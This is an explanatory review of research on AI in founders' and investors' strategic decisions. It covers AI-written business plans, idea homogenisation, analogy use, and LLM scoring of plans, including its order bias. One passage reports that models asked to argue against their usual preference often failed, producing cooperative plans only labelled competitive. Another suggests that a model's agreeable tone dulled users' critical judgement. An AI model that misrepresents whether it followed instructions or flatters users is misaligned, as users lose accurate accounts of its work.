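# AI in the strategic decisions of entrepreneurs and investors: what the evidence shows

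## What a strategic decision is and how to tell whether AI improved it

Entrepreneurs, managers and investors now consult artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide what a company should do. They usually use large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions and write in ordinary language. A founder might ask one to draft or critique a business plan, and an investor might ask which of several hundred applications deserve a meeting. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites a survey in which 47% of people who founded a business in 2024 used such tools, more than double the share for 2023.

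Computers became useful for strategic decisions later than for financial trading. Algorithms already made more than 78% of trading decisions by 2020, according to a figure from the US markets regulator quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024). Trading relies on numbers, which programs handle well. Strategists work from text such as news stories, customer interviews and market reports, and they also produce text, including plans, memos and speeches. Software could do little with this material before LLMs.

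### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision is a choice among long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs. Decision-makers choose under uncertainty and learn slowly, from noisy feedback, whether they were right. Suppose a founder has built a sensor that warns when a refrigerator is about to fail. She can sell it to restaurants, which are numerous and buy quickly but pay little. Or she can sell it to hospital pharmacies, which pay well to protect their medicines but take a year or more to approve a supplier. She has enough money to try only one.

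*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) defines a strategic decision by how many other choices depend on it, rather than by its stakes, though hers are high. Choosing hospitals would commit her to a safety certificate, a higher price and salespeople who understand procurement. A rival might respond by taking the restaurants. The customers she wins now will also affect which markets she can enter in three years.

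Forecasting next month's orders is a simpler kind of problem. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with an umbrella and a rain dance. Let x be the decision, y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of changing the decision is then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x)

The first term is the value of the action itself, which depends on y and so requires a prediction of it. An umbrella is useful only if it rains. The second term measures how much the action changes the outcome. It is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so the decision depends on whether dancing causes rain.

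When the founder orders parts for next month, she mainly needs a forecast, much like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. When she chooses a market, she needs to forecast what pharmacies will buy and also consider how her own price, certificate and sales effort will affect that demand. A small investor who picks companies without getting involved in them is closer to the umbrella case than she is.

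*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, ranks strategic questions by the depth of reasoning they require. The lowest level is predicting what will happen if a trend continues. The next two are predicting the effects of a familiar action and predicting the effects of an action the firm has never tried. The highest is inventing a new account of how a business could work. The essay places AI's present strength at the lowest level, but it predicts that firms will first hand over decisions where performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how much reasoning they require.

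### What AI might change in the process

Csaszar and colleagues divide strategic work into generating options and evaluating them, a split that goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 model of problem-solving. For the founder, generating means thinking of new markets, such as blood banks or fishing boats, to add to her original two, and drafting a plan for each. Evaluating means judging which plan will do best. Researchers use the term "strategic foresight" for the ability to judge this correctly in advance. A tool can be good at generating and poor at evaluating, or the reverse, and ten persuasive plans are little help to a founder who can't tell which will work.

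AI could alter three mental processes that underlie strategic decisions. One is search, which means trying out alternatives until one is good enough. An LLM makes search quick and easy, though Csaszar and his co-authors doubted that models of 2024 quality would improve the results much. Ideas from such models tend to cluster around what is most common in the training text, and rival firms that search with the same tool may end up with much the same plan, a narrowing that researchers call homogenisation.

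Representation is the simplified picture of a problem that a person uses to make a decision, including which factors count and how heavily. Our founder may be thinking only about price and speed of sale. An LLM might add the cost of certification, or her liability if the sensor fails and a fridge full of vaccine spoils. Business schools teach short frameworks such as Porter's Five Forces, a checklist of the competitive pressures on an industry. These frameworks are probably short because managers struggle to consider more factors at once. An LLM can consider more, and editing its prompt to change which factors it considers is easier than changing a manager's mind.

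Aggregation combines several fallible judgements into a better one, by a vote or by splitting the problem into parts. The founder could have one model answer first as a hospital buyer, then as a restaurant owner and then as an insurer. It is unclear how closely such simulated people resemble real ones. The 2024 paper presents all of its discussion of the three processes as conjecture.

### Four yardsticks

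Suppose an LLM writes the hospital plan and the founder follows it. Researchers have used four measures to judge whether AI improved a decision like hers, and those measures can lead to different conclusions.

Judges' ratings are the quickest measure to collect. One experiment used them to compare AI-written plans with those of applicants to a start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and mentoring. However, judges see only the written plan, which can be plausible and wrong. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, tested how well judges' scores predicted later outcomes in a Nigerian business plan competition. Trained local experts marked anonymous plans, averaging 13,000 words, on ten criteria. Three years later the researchers had data on more than 2,100 entrants, and the scores had no correlation with survival, employment, sales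 or profits. Machine learning on 566 variables did little better than simple models, and even the best models identified only about a fifth of the firms that reached the top tenth.

That result covers only plans that had already passed a first screening, so it doesn't tell us whether judges can spot the hopeless plans. A smaller study in Ghana found that judges' scores had some predictive power. Still, the first result is a good reason not to treat a high rating as a forecast of success.

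Agreement with experts is easy to measure wherever old scores exist, by having the model score the same plans and computing the correlation. But Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that without knowing what happened to the ventures, nobody can say whether the experts or the model were right, and that strong agreement may come from shared bias. If investors habitually overrate medical products, and the model learned from what investors write, they will agree about the founder's hospital plan because both overrate such products.

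Whether AI improved a strategic decision depends on later outcomes, such as whether the firm survives or how much money it raises. But a single outcome may measure only part of a firm's success. Money raised from crowdfunding backers, for example, isn't profit. The comparison is also incomplete, because a founder who chose to sell to hospitals never sees how selling to restaurants would have turned out. And one success can be luck, so testing anyone's foresight takes many decisions.

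Revenue and profit come closest to what an owner wants, and a field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya used them. But they are also the measures in which the effect of a single piece of advice is hardest to detect. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes firm performance as "a distant and noisy outcome". In the Nigerian data, for example, a firm at the 90th percentile of competition winners still in business earned 100 times the profit of one at the 10th. When profits vary that much, a study needs a great many firms to detect an effect. Csaszar and colleagues also note that a better product or a cheaper process does not guarantee higher profit, since rivals may have improved as well.

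The founder's plan can be judged by all four measures. Investors give the hospital plan 8 out of 10 and the restaurant plan 6. A second LLM ranks them the same way, so it agrees perfectly with the experts. Two years later, her company is alive and has signed three hospitals, which counts as a success in any study of survival. But approval took eighteen months, the company is losing money, and a competitor that sold to restaurants is making a comfortable profit. The plan succeeds on three measures and fails on the one she cares about most. Even that failure doesn't prove the advice was bad, because hospitals may have been the better choice and a spending freeze that nobody could have foreseen may have disrupted the plan.

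### AI alone, a person alone, or both

Judging whether AI improved a decision also requires a comparison. Studies can test the AI alone, a person alone, or a person with AI, and comparing different pairs answers different questions. Suppose founders working alone pick the better market 60 times in 100, founders with an LLM 70 times, and the LLM alone 75 times. The founders did better with the LLM than without it, but worse than the LLM did alone.

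How the groups are formed matters as much. Founders who choose to use AI may be richer or more curious than those who don't, and either trait could explain why their firms do better. Assigning the tool at random deals with this, because the groups then differ only by chance in everything else. Organisers of the Nigerian competition drew 720 of its 1,200 grant winners at random from the semi-finalists. Comparing these winners with the semi-finalists who missed out showed that the grants raised survival, sales and profits. Comparing top scorers with everyone else could not have shown this, because the top scorers might have done better even without a grant.

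To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the SD is two points, a one-point gap is half an SD. The AI-written plans in the accelerator experiment scored 0.14 SD higher than the founders' own. For scores that follow a bell curve, that lifts a plan from the 50th percentile to about the 56th in ratings, which may not capture everything that matters about a plan.

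*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used this unit to pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, on tasks of all kinds. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 SD, enough to move a middling performer to about the 70th percentile. But where studies had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is much help in predicting how AI would affect a founder's choice of market.

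### When a forecast is really a memory

A model tested on past events may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, a problem that arises less often with people. Suppose a company began selling refrigerator sensors to hospitals in 2021 and later collapsed. An LLM asked whether the company would succeed may answer correctly because its training data included news of the collapse. This can happen with any event before the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data.

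There is good evidence that this happens. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* reports that the statistical trace of memorisation in that 2025 study collapses for events after the cutoff, as expected if the model had been drawing on known outcomes. In finance, *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests in which much of the extra return from LLM-based trading disappeared after researchers controlled for leakage and for survivorship bias, the distortion from studying only companies that still exist.

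Researchers can remove names and dates, though a famous company may still be recognisable. They can also use only events after the model's training cutoff, which prevents it from having seen the outcomes in training but leaves few cases to study. The cleanest solution is a prospective test, in which forecasters record their predictions before the outcome exists. Csaszar and colleagues ran one on live Kickstarter crowdfunding projects, and put the forecasts in a public archive before anyone knew how much the projects would raise.

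### Old models in new papers

Most published experiments on strategic decisions used models ranging from GPT-3.5, which wrote the plans in the accelerator experiment, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took part in the Kickstarter tournament in autumn 2025. Founders and investors in late 2026 use far stronger models.

The whole literature on LLMs has this problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by roughly four points a year. Many of the testing dates were estimates, and in the papers that gave a date, the gap was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Faster journals would only partly solve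 this. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined journal articles published after a newer version of their model had come out, and found that in 81% of cases the newer version already existed when the journal received the manuscript.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) suggests that claims about what a model can do, or which model is best, go out of date fastest, while findings about trust, learning and working habits tend to last longer. Iacono cites a set of real programming problems on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though under different test conditions. After jumps of that size, a finding that GPT-3.5 wrote plans about as well as founders did is probably a low estimate of what current models can do.

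Iacono has not tested the proposed scheme, but Vaccaro and colleagues provide some support for its slower-ageing half. Their earlier analysis, from 2024, covered mostly older, non-generative AI and shared almost no studies with the later one. It also found that people did better with AI than without it (by 0.64 SD), and that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 SD). The pattern hardly changed even though the AI had changed a great deal, so an experiment from 2024 on whether people ignore good advice may still describe people today. It is less certain to describe a founder who has seen a model be right for a year, because the people in most experiments had only just started using theirs.

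## Generating business plans and strategic options with AI

Applicants to one European start-up accelerator had to describe the problem their company addressed, their solution, their market and how they would reach customers. Csaszar and colleagues kept the founders' descriptions of the problem and had GPT-3.5 write the other three parts. They then asked investors to rate the AI versions and the founders' own plans.

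### The accelerator experiment

The accelerator gives each company it accepts €30,000, office space, mentoring and legal help. It received 309 applications in 2021 and 2022 and accepted 27. The researchers set aside incomplete plans, plans in the local language and unusually long or short ones, then drew five accepted and five rejected plans at random. They had an LLM correct typos and formatting in the founders' original plans so that spelling mistakes wouldn't lower the founders' scores.

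In February 2024, 250 people from a US survey panel rated the plans. All had experience in angel investing, venture capital or private equity, though on average they had made fewer than four investments each. Every evaluator read ten unlabelled plans and saw either the founder's version or the AI version of each, chosen at random. That produced 2,500 ratings, which the researchers analysed with the equation

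score = β × AI + plan effect + evaluator effect + noise

The variable AI equals 1 for a machine-written version and 0 for a founder's. The plan effect removes differences in how appealing the ten ideas were, and the evaluator effect removes differences in how harshly evaluators mark. β is then the average gap in marks between the two versions of the same idea.

| Gap between the AI version and the founder's | All ten plans | Five rejected plans | Five accepted plans |
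|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | +0.14 SD | +0.29 SD | 0 |
| Recommended for acceptance | +5 points | +7 points | +3 points |
| Wanted an introduction | +3 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Stated likelihood of investing | +2.6 points | +5.9 points | −0.8 points |

Evaluators recommended 57% of the founders' plans, so a gain of five points is modest. GPT-3.5's advantage in overall score came entirely from the comparison with plans that the accelerator had rejected. Its plans scored about the same as those of the founders who were accepted.

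The gains also varied across the five qualities that evaluators scored. GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.23 SD higher on writing and on execution, meaning that evaluators found the plans clearer and the next steps more convincing. They scored less than 0.1 SD higher on investment potential and viability. The difference on innovation was 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of that advantage may come from how the researchers matched the lengths of the two versions. In one of their prompts for producing a longer draft, they told the model to add what venture capitalists like to know, named several of the criteria on the evaluators' form, and invited "flair". The model had no information about the company beyond the founder's description of the problem, so any details it added about the team or the finances were invented, whereas a founder has to describe her real team.

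With 2,500 ratings, the researchers could measure precisely how evaluators felt about these ten plans, but ten plans provide little evidence of how another plan would fare. Nobody invested any money. The evaluators preferred the plans that the accelerator had accepted by roughly 0.55 SD, so their ratings weren't random, but this shows only that two groups of people reading applications tended to agree. In the Nigerian competition, such readers' scores didn't predict which firms would do well.

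### Working with a model instead of handing over the plan

The accelerator experiment had no group of founders who wrote their plans with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, is closer to how people usually use these tools, although its participants were employees developing products. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4, during a one-day online workshop. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care and oral care. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the 550 proposals.

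Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher, individuals with AI 0.37 SD higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 SD higher. For people working alone, AI improved scores at least as much as a colleague did. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

AI also broadened what people proposed. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff market-led ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. An engineer who founds a sensor company may need this kind of help most, since she knows a lot about refrigerators but perhaps nothing about how hospitals buy equipment.

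The AI-assisted proposals were more than twice as long as the others, and in many of them over three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the model. The experts may therefore have been rewarding polish, but the researchers offer fairly good evidence against this. Participants first listed five short ideas and then chose one to develop, and AI had already raised the average quality of the five before anyone wrote a full proposal.

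People with AI were worse at choosing the best of their own five ideas. They picked it about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. The researchers suspect that the model's agreeable tone made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't worked them out themselves. The AI groups still developed better ideas on average because all five of their candidates were better to begin with.

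Harvard Business Review's *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity* (2024) describes a less encouraging study of teams at four companies in Europe and the United States. Teams with ChatGPT produced only slightly more ideas than teams without it, and their solutions were no better overall, yet they became more confident in their problem-solving. At Procter & Gamble, AI users were less confident than those working without it that their proposal would rank in the top tenth. The Procter & Gamble staff first had an hour of training with the tool, which may partly explain why the studies differ on quality, but their results are hard to reconcile fully.

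### Borrowing a strategy from another industry

Strategists often find options by analogy, asking which familiar business theirs resembles. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) distinguishes retrieval, which is bringing possible analogies to mind, from matching, which is choosing the one whose causes and effects work the same way as the problem's.

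Their example is a drone manufacturer that wants to stop selling drones and charge customers for each hour of flight instead. It would keep ownership of the drones and maintain them. The first analogy that comes to mind is razors and blades, where a company sells a durable handle and then earns money from refills. Both businesses combine a durable product with regular income. A less obvious analogy is Rolls-Royce, which charges for jet engines by the hour of use.

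| | Drone service | Razors and blades | Jet engines by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment | Manufacturer | Customer | Manufacturer |
| What the customer keeps paying for | Hours flown | Blades | Hours of use |
| Effect of replacement parts on the maker's profit | Lower it | Raise it | Lower it |

The difference in the last row matters most. A razor company gains when a blade wears out and the customer buys another, but the drone company would pay for every broken rotor itself, so it needs drones that rarely break and customers who fly them often. If its managers copied the razor business, they might build cheap drones with short-lived parts and lose money on each one. The refrigerator-sensor founder would face the same question if she rented sensors to hospitals instead of selling them.

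To test retrieval and matching, Sen and his co-authors gave 199 business students and eight LLMs two stories, followed by a problem to solve. In one story, a doctor treats a tumour by splitting a strong beam of radiation into weaker ones that converge on it. The other, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias. The first story contained the idea needed to solve a factory's supply problem, and the second contained the idea needed for a problem about a staff training pilot. Some participants got a hint that they could use one of the stories.

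The researchers measured precision, the share of the analogies people used that fit the problem, and recall, the share of the fitting analogies available that people used. Without a hint, seven students said they had used the radiation story, and it fit the problem for three of them, so precision was 3/7, or 43%. The story fit the problem that 48 students had faced, so recall was 3/48, or 6%.

With a hint, the students' precision rose to 70% to 75%, but their recall was still only 20% to 40%. The models' recall was close to 100%, meaning they almost never missed the right story, but they often applied the wrong one too. With the hint, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came near the students' precision. Without it, most models' precision was close to zero.

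This result has limits. The students were careful about which stories they used, but they mostly failed to solve the problems. Even with the hint, only 9% solved the factory problem and 37% the training one, while reasoning models solved at least 60%. Sen and colleagues suspect that the models treated the hint as an instruction to use an analogy whether or not it fitted. The students were also strategy novices. The models included GPT-4 and o3-mini, and current models may well be better at matching stories to problems.

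When reasoning models chose the wrong story, they often justified it with a sensible-sounding argument. Some took the radiation story to mean that each department needed its own training programme, just as the doctor had divided the beam. That is reasonable advice in general, but it ignores the actual flaw, that the pilot's results came from a biased sample. Before accepting an analogy, a founder can guard against this mistake by writing out a table like the one for the drones, with rows for who owns what, who pays for what and which events cost the seller money.

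### When everyone gets the same idea

A tool that retrieves so widely should give each founder plenty of options. That doesn't prevent homogenisation among founders who use the same models.

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's business ideas with those from a public contest on the circular economy, which means reusing materials instead of discarding them. The contest drew 125 people from around the world, and the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write competing ideas. Each of 300 evaluators then judged 13 of the 234 solutions. The crowd's ideas were more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality.

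An earlier version of the paper, by Boussioux and Lane (2023), suggests that the model's ideas may have seemed valuable because they stayed close to the central patterns in its training data. If so, this closeness made the ideas sound workable but also made them less original. Much of the crowd's novelty may have come from having over a hundred people with different jobs and backgrounds. A founder choosing whether to use AI can't supply that variety alone, with or without a model.

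In the Procter & Gamble data, proposals written with AI were closer in meaning to one another than those written without it. The gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas was about the same with AI as without it, so each person still had ideas of mixed quality to choose from and might not notice the loss of variety across the group. Opening moves in professional Go similarly converged after AI programs became stronger than people.

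A strategy can become less profitable when competitors choose it too. Suppose ten start-ups make refrigerator sensors and each asks an AI model which market to enter. If all ten get the answer "hospital pharmacies", each plan is sound on its own, but the start-ups will compete for the same buyers and push the price down. Restaurants, which looked like the weaker market, might then be the better choice for a start-up that ignored the advice.

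Romasanta, Thomas and Levina named this tendency "trendslop" in 2026. They gave LLMs strategic choices and found, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the models favoured answers that matched current buzzwords over those that best fitted the company described. The researchers compared an LLM to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". Csaszar and his co-authors made a similar but milder comparison in 2024, judging most of GPT-4's scenarios for the future of business schools to be about what an MBA student would produce.

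A small follow-up suggests that vague questions cause part of the problem. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* describes 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four strategic choices, such as whether to collaborate or compete. Details about the organisation shifted both models' recommendations. GPT-4o could reverse its advice completely and state the new advice more firmly. This is encouraging for a founder who describes her company properly, but nobody tested whether the new advice was better, and firmer wording is no evidence that it was. Ten sensor companies with similar customers and costs would also describe themselves in similar terms, so they might still get similar advice.

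### Prompting for a wider range

Asking GPT-4 the same question in many separate conversations is a poor way to get variety, because each conversation starts from the same point and tends to return to the same popular answers. Boussioux and colleagues compared this with a sequential method, in which they kept GPT-4 in one conversation and told it to make each new idea different from those before. The sequential ideas did better. According to notes on the study in Business Data Solutions' *The Crowdless Future?* (2026), average novelty was 3.51 for the human crowd, 3.23 for GPT-4 in separate conversations and 3.47 for GPT-4 in a single one, so the sequential method closed most of the gap with the crowd.

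For the sensor founder, that means keeping the list of markets in the conversation and saying how the next one must differ. She could ask for a market where the buyer doesn't use the refrigerator, then for one where nobody pays for the sensor directly. The second request might turn up insurers, since spoiled medicines cost them money. This is more demanding than asking for "ten creative ideas", because she has to decide which differences matter.

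A founder can also ask a model for the case against her plan. When Csaszar and his co-authors described a new billion-dollar business school to GPT-4 and told it to play devil's advocate, it gave fifteen objections, all of which they found reasonable. They did not test whether such objections lead to better decisions. Models also don't always argue the side they are assigned. In the trendslop follow-up, the researcher told the models to argue against their usual preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply in 75% of runs, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. A founder who asks for a ruthlessly competitive plan may therefore get a cooperative one that is only labeled competitive.

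### Three choices before asking for a plan

The founder should probably frame the problem herself. In the accelerator results, accepted founders outscored rejected ones by about 0.55 SD. When GPT-3.5 wrote everything after the problem statement for both groups, a gap of about 0.26 SD remained. Because the same model wrote both sets of plans, much of the remaining gap presumably came from the problems the founders chose and how they described them. With five plans in each group, this is only suggestive, but it agrees with the Harvard Business Review article, which recommends defining the problem precisely before turning to AI.

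How many options she should request depends on how well she can judge them. Suppose the quality of the options follows a bell curve and her judgement has a correlation of r with true quality. If she picks the option she likes best out of n, its expected quality is

r × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve)

measured in SDs above the average option. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred. If her judgement is weak, with r = 0.3, going from ten options to a hundred raises the expected quality of her choice from 0.46 to 0.75 SD. If she can improve her judgement to r = 0.6, perhaps by talking to a few hospital buyers, she gets 0.92 SD from just ten. The formula also assumes that the options are independent. A hundred variations on selling to hospitals may be worth no more than five or six separate ideas, and she would still have to read them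 all.

The founder also has to decide whether to write down her own ideas before using the model. The Harvard Business Review article advises people to brainstorm alone first. Similarly, Sen and colleagues suggest that people and models look for analogies separately and compare them afterwards, so that people keep their skill at retrieving them. Neither group has tested whether working separately first produces better strategies. The case for it is strongest when the founder knows things that the model can't, such as which pharmacist returned her call or how often her prototype gave a false alarm. Writing alone for half an hour gets those facts into the plan before the model's more fluent version makes them seem unimportant. For a routine section on a market she has never worked in, she has little to lose by letting the model write first.

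## Scoring business plans: how far AI agrees with investors

A start-up competition may receive hundreds of plans and have time to discuss only a few dozen. Its organisers could have an LLM score every plan and pass the highest-scoring ones to human judges. In the second half of their 2024 study, Csaszar and colleagues used past applications to a business school's competition to test how closely an LLM's scores match investors' scores.

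### The competition study

The competition gave its winners €85,000 in seed money and prizes. Its first-round judges were venture capitalists and angel investors, many of whom had founded companies themselves. The researchers obtained all 731 plans from the last ten rounds, each about 1,500 words, and kept the 138 that relied on text rather than images. Three to five judges had scored each plan, for a total of 541 evaluations by 137 people.

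GPT-3.5 then scored the same plans from 0% to 100% on the ten criteria the judges had used. The researchers told it to act as an experienced venture capitalist who had written a textbook on start-up investing. It listed pros and cons for each criterion, named the plan's two strongest and two weakest points, and then gave scores. The researchers repeated this three times per plan and averaged the results.

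The AI averages correlated at 0.52 with the judges' averages, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the judges' scores. With only 138 plans, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.63. The relationship held for plans submitted after the model's training cutoff, so memory of past winners probably doesn't explain it.

Agreement varied a lot by criterion. The figures below show how many standard deviations higher the judges' mark was when the AI's mark was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for differences between rounds.

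| Criterion | Rise in judges' mark |
|---|---|
| Financials | 0.57 |
| Team | 0.46 |
| Execution plan | 0.40 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.38 |
| Viability | 0.35 |
| Writing | 0.30 |
| Market opportunity | 0.28 |
| Potential to invest | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.24 |
| Innovation | 0.21 |

A plan either contains a financial forecast or it doesn't, whereas judging innovation requires knowing what else exists. This difference may explain some of the spread in the model's results, but probably not all of it, because writing quality can be judged entirely from the page and reached only 0.30. Some of the spread may also come from the judges, if they agreed with one another more on some criteria than on others.

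### How much investors agree with one another

The researchers also calculated intraclass correlations, which measure how consistently different evaluators score the same plans. The correlation was 0.25 between individual judges and 0.51 between the AI average and the judges' average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares one person with another, while the second compares an average of three GPT-3.5 runs with an average of about four people. Averaging reduces noise, which raises agreement even if nobody's judgement has improved, so the figures don't show that GPT-3.5 agreed with investors twice as well as they agreed with each other.

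A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges when single judges have a reliability of r:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four judges and r = 0.25, the expected correlation between the panel's average scores and those of a second panel of four similar investors reading the same plans is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. No evaluator could be expected to correlate with the first panel's averages above about 0.76, the square root of 0.57, because about 43% of the variation in those averages is noise.

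| Evaluator | Correlation with a panel of four judges |
|---|---|
| One more judge | 0.38 (expected) |
| GPT-3.5, average of three runs | 0.52 (observed) |
| Four more judges | 0.57 (expected) |
| An unlimited number of judges | 0.76 (expected) |

On these figures, GPT-3.5 was equivalent to between two and three extra judges, though the uncertainty in the 0.52 means the number could be anywhere from about one to seven. The calculation also assumes that judges make independent errors. If the 0.25 partly reflects some judges marking more harshly than others, judges agree on the ranking of plans more than it suggests, and the AI was equivalent to fewer of them.

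A model whose scores have a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores is much safer for removing the weakest plans than for choosing finalists, at least by the judges' own standard. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the AI's bottom fifth would lose only about 4% of the plans in the judges' top fifth. Rejecting the AI's bottom half would lose about 21% of them, and keeping only its top fifth would lose about 55%.

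Experts also disagree about business ideas in other settings. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in their fields and used a shared scoring guide, yet their agreement on exact scores was often close to zero, the level expected by chance. Innovativeness was among the criteria with higher agreement, at 0.33 for language technology and 0.46 for materials chemistry. The difficulty of agreeing about innovation may therefore not fully explain GPT-3.5's weak result on it, although the two settings differ in many ways.

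The experts seemed to agree more about which ideas belonged in the better half. Hirota and his co-authors measured this by dividing the number of ideas that both experts put in the better half by the number that at least one of them did. Two people choosing halves at random would score about 0.33, and some of the reported values, such as 0.33 and 0.42, are at or near that level. Rough sorting is probably easier than exact scoring, but these results support that less strongly than they first appear to.

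When given only the scoring guide, the AI judges also had near-zero agreement with the experts on many criteria. Adding examples of past scores improved agreement, usually more so when the examples came from the expert whose scores the model was meant to match. For instance, one expert gave an idea for a tool to customise medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The model also gave it a 2 when given that expert's earlier scores, but a 4 when given a mixture of other experts' scores. An investment firm that wants a model to apply its standards should therefore supply its own past scores, though the model may then copy the firm's blind spots.

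### Order bias and the value of many evaluations

The competition study used averages of three runs. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, examined single AI evaluations and found them inconsistent and biased. They ran two studies with 60 business models each. The first used business models written by AI, and the second used ones that people had submitted to a competition. LLMs from five developers had to choose which of two business models from the same industry was more likely to succeed.

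Many of the choices depended on which business model came first. Suppose an investor shows an LLM the refrigerator-sensor founder's restaurant plan followed by her hospital plan, and it picks restaurants. He then swaps the order, and it picks hospitals. It chose the first plan both times, so neither answer is much evidence of which plan is better. If he had asked only once, he would have recorded a winner without noticing the effect of order.

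An evaluator that chose at random would pick the same plan in both orders half the time, while one that always picked the first plan would never do so. Random noise therefore pulls consistency towards 50%, and a figure well below 50% is evidence of a preference for one position. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a research summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that consistency in the first study ranged from 42.2% for Claude 2 with a basic prompt to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. In the second, it ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5, the model from the competition study, when prompted to reason step by step, to 78.1% for Llama 3.

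Doshi and his co-authors then combined evaluations across LLMs, prompts and assigned roles such as founder, investor and industry expert. The combined scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with those of human experts in both studies. For rank order alone, the correlation was 0.72 in the second study but 0.46 in the first, about the same as for people without expertise. The combined scores and the experts had the same top business model in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. Non-experts matched the experts' top choice in two of ten in the first study. With around six business models per industry, random guessing would match it in one or two.

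Adding more evaluations improved agreement more than varying the models, roles and prompts did. This is useful to anyone with access to only one or two models, since they can easily run them again.

Order bias is much smaller in some newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of two answers, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. For two models from 2024, the differences were 37 and 21 percentage points. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6 points.

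Other 2026 studies suggest that order bias remains a problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose the better of two summaries. When the order was swapped, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. These figures include random changes, which Lukassen and his co-authors subtract, and come from different models than theirs, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. Among the 21 models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), order bias was lowest in the most capable ones and highest in small, cheap ones. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second option, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. None of these tests used business plans, so an investor should measure the bias on real applications.

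Verdicts that change with the order of the options contain little information. For the four models in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), stable verdicts matched the reference answer in 60% to 69% of cases, while unstable ones matched it in 47% to 51%, about what chance would give. This supports the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) of accepting a verdict if it stays the same when the order is swapped and recording a tie otherwise.

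Swapping the order doesn't remove other biases. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 models tended to judge a better answer less favourably when it contained padding, an emotional tone or an invented citation, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A founder who padded her plan to score higher with an older model might therefore score lower with a newer one.

### Agreement is not accuracy

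A correlation between a model's scores and investors' scores is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because both may share the same biases. If the judges' scores have no correlation with later success, as in the Nigerian competition, an AI whose scores correlate at 0.52 with theirs could have any correlation with success from −0.85 to +0.85.

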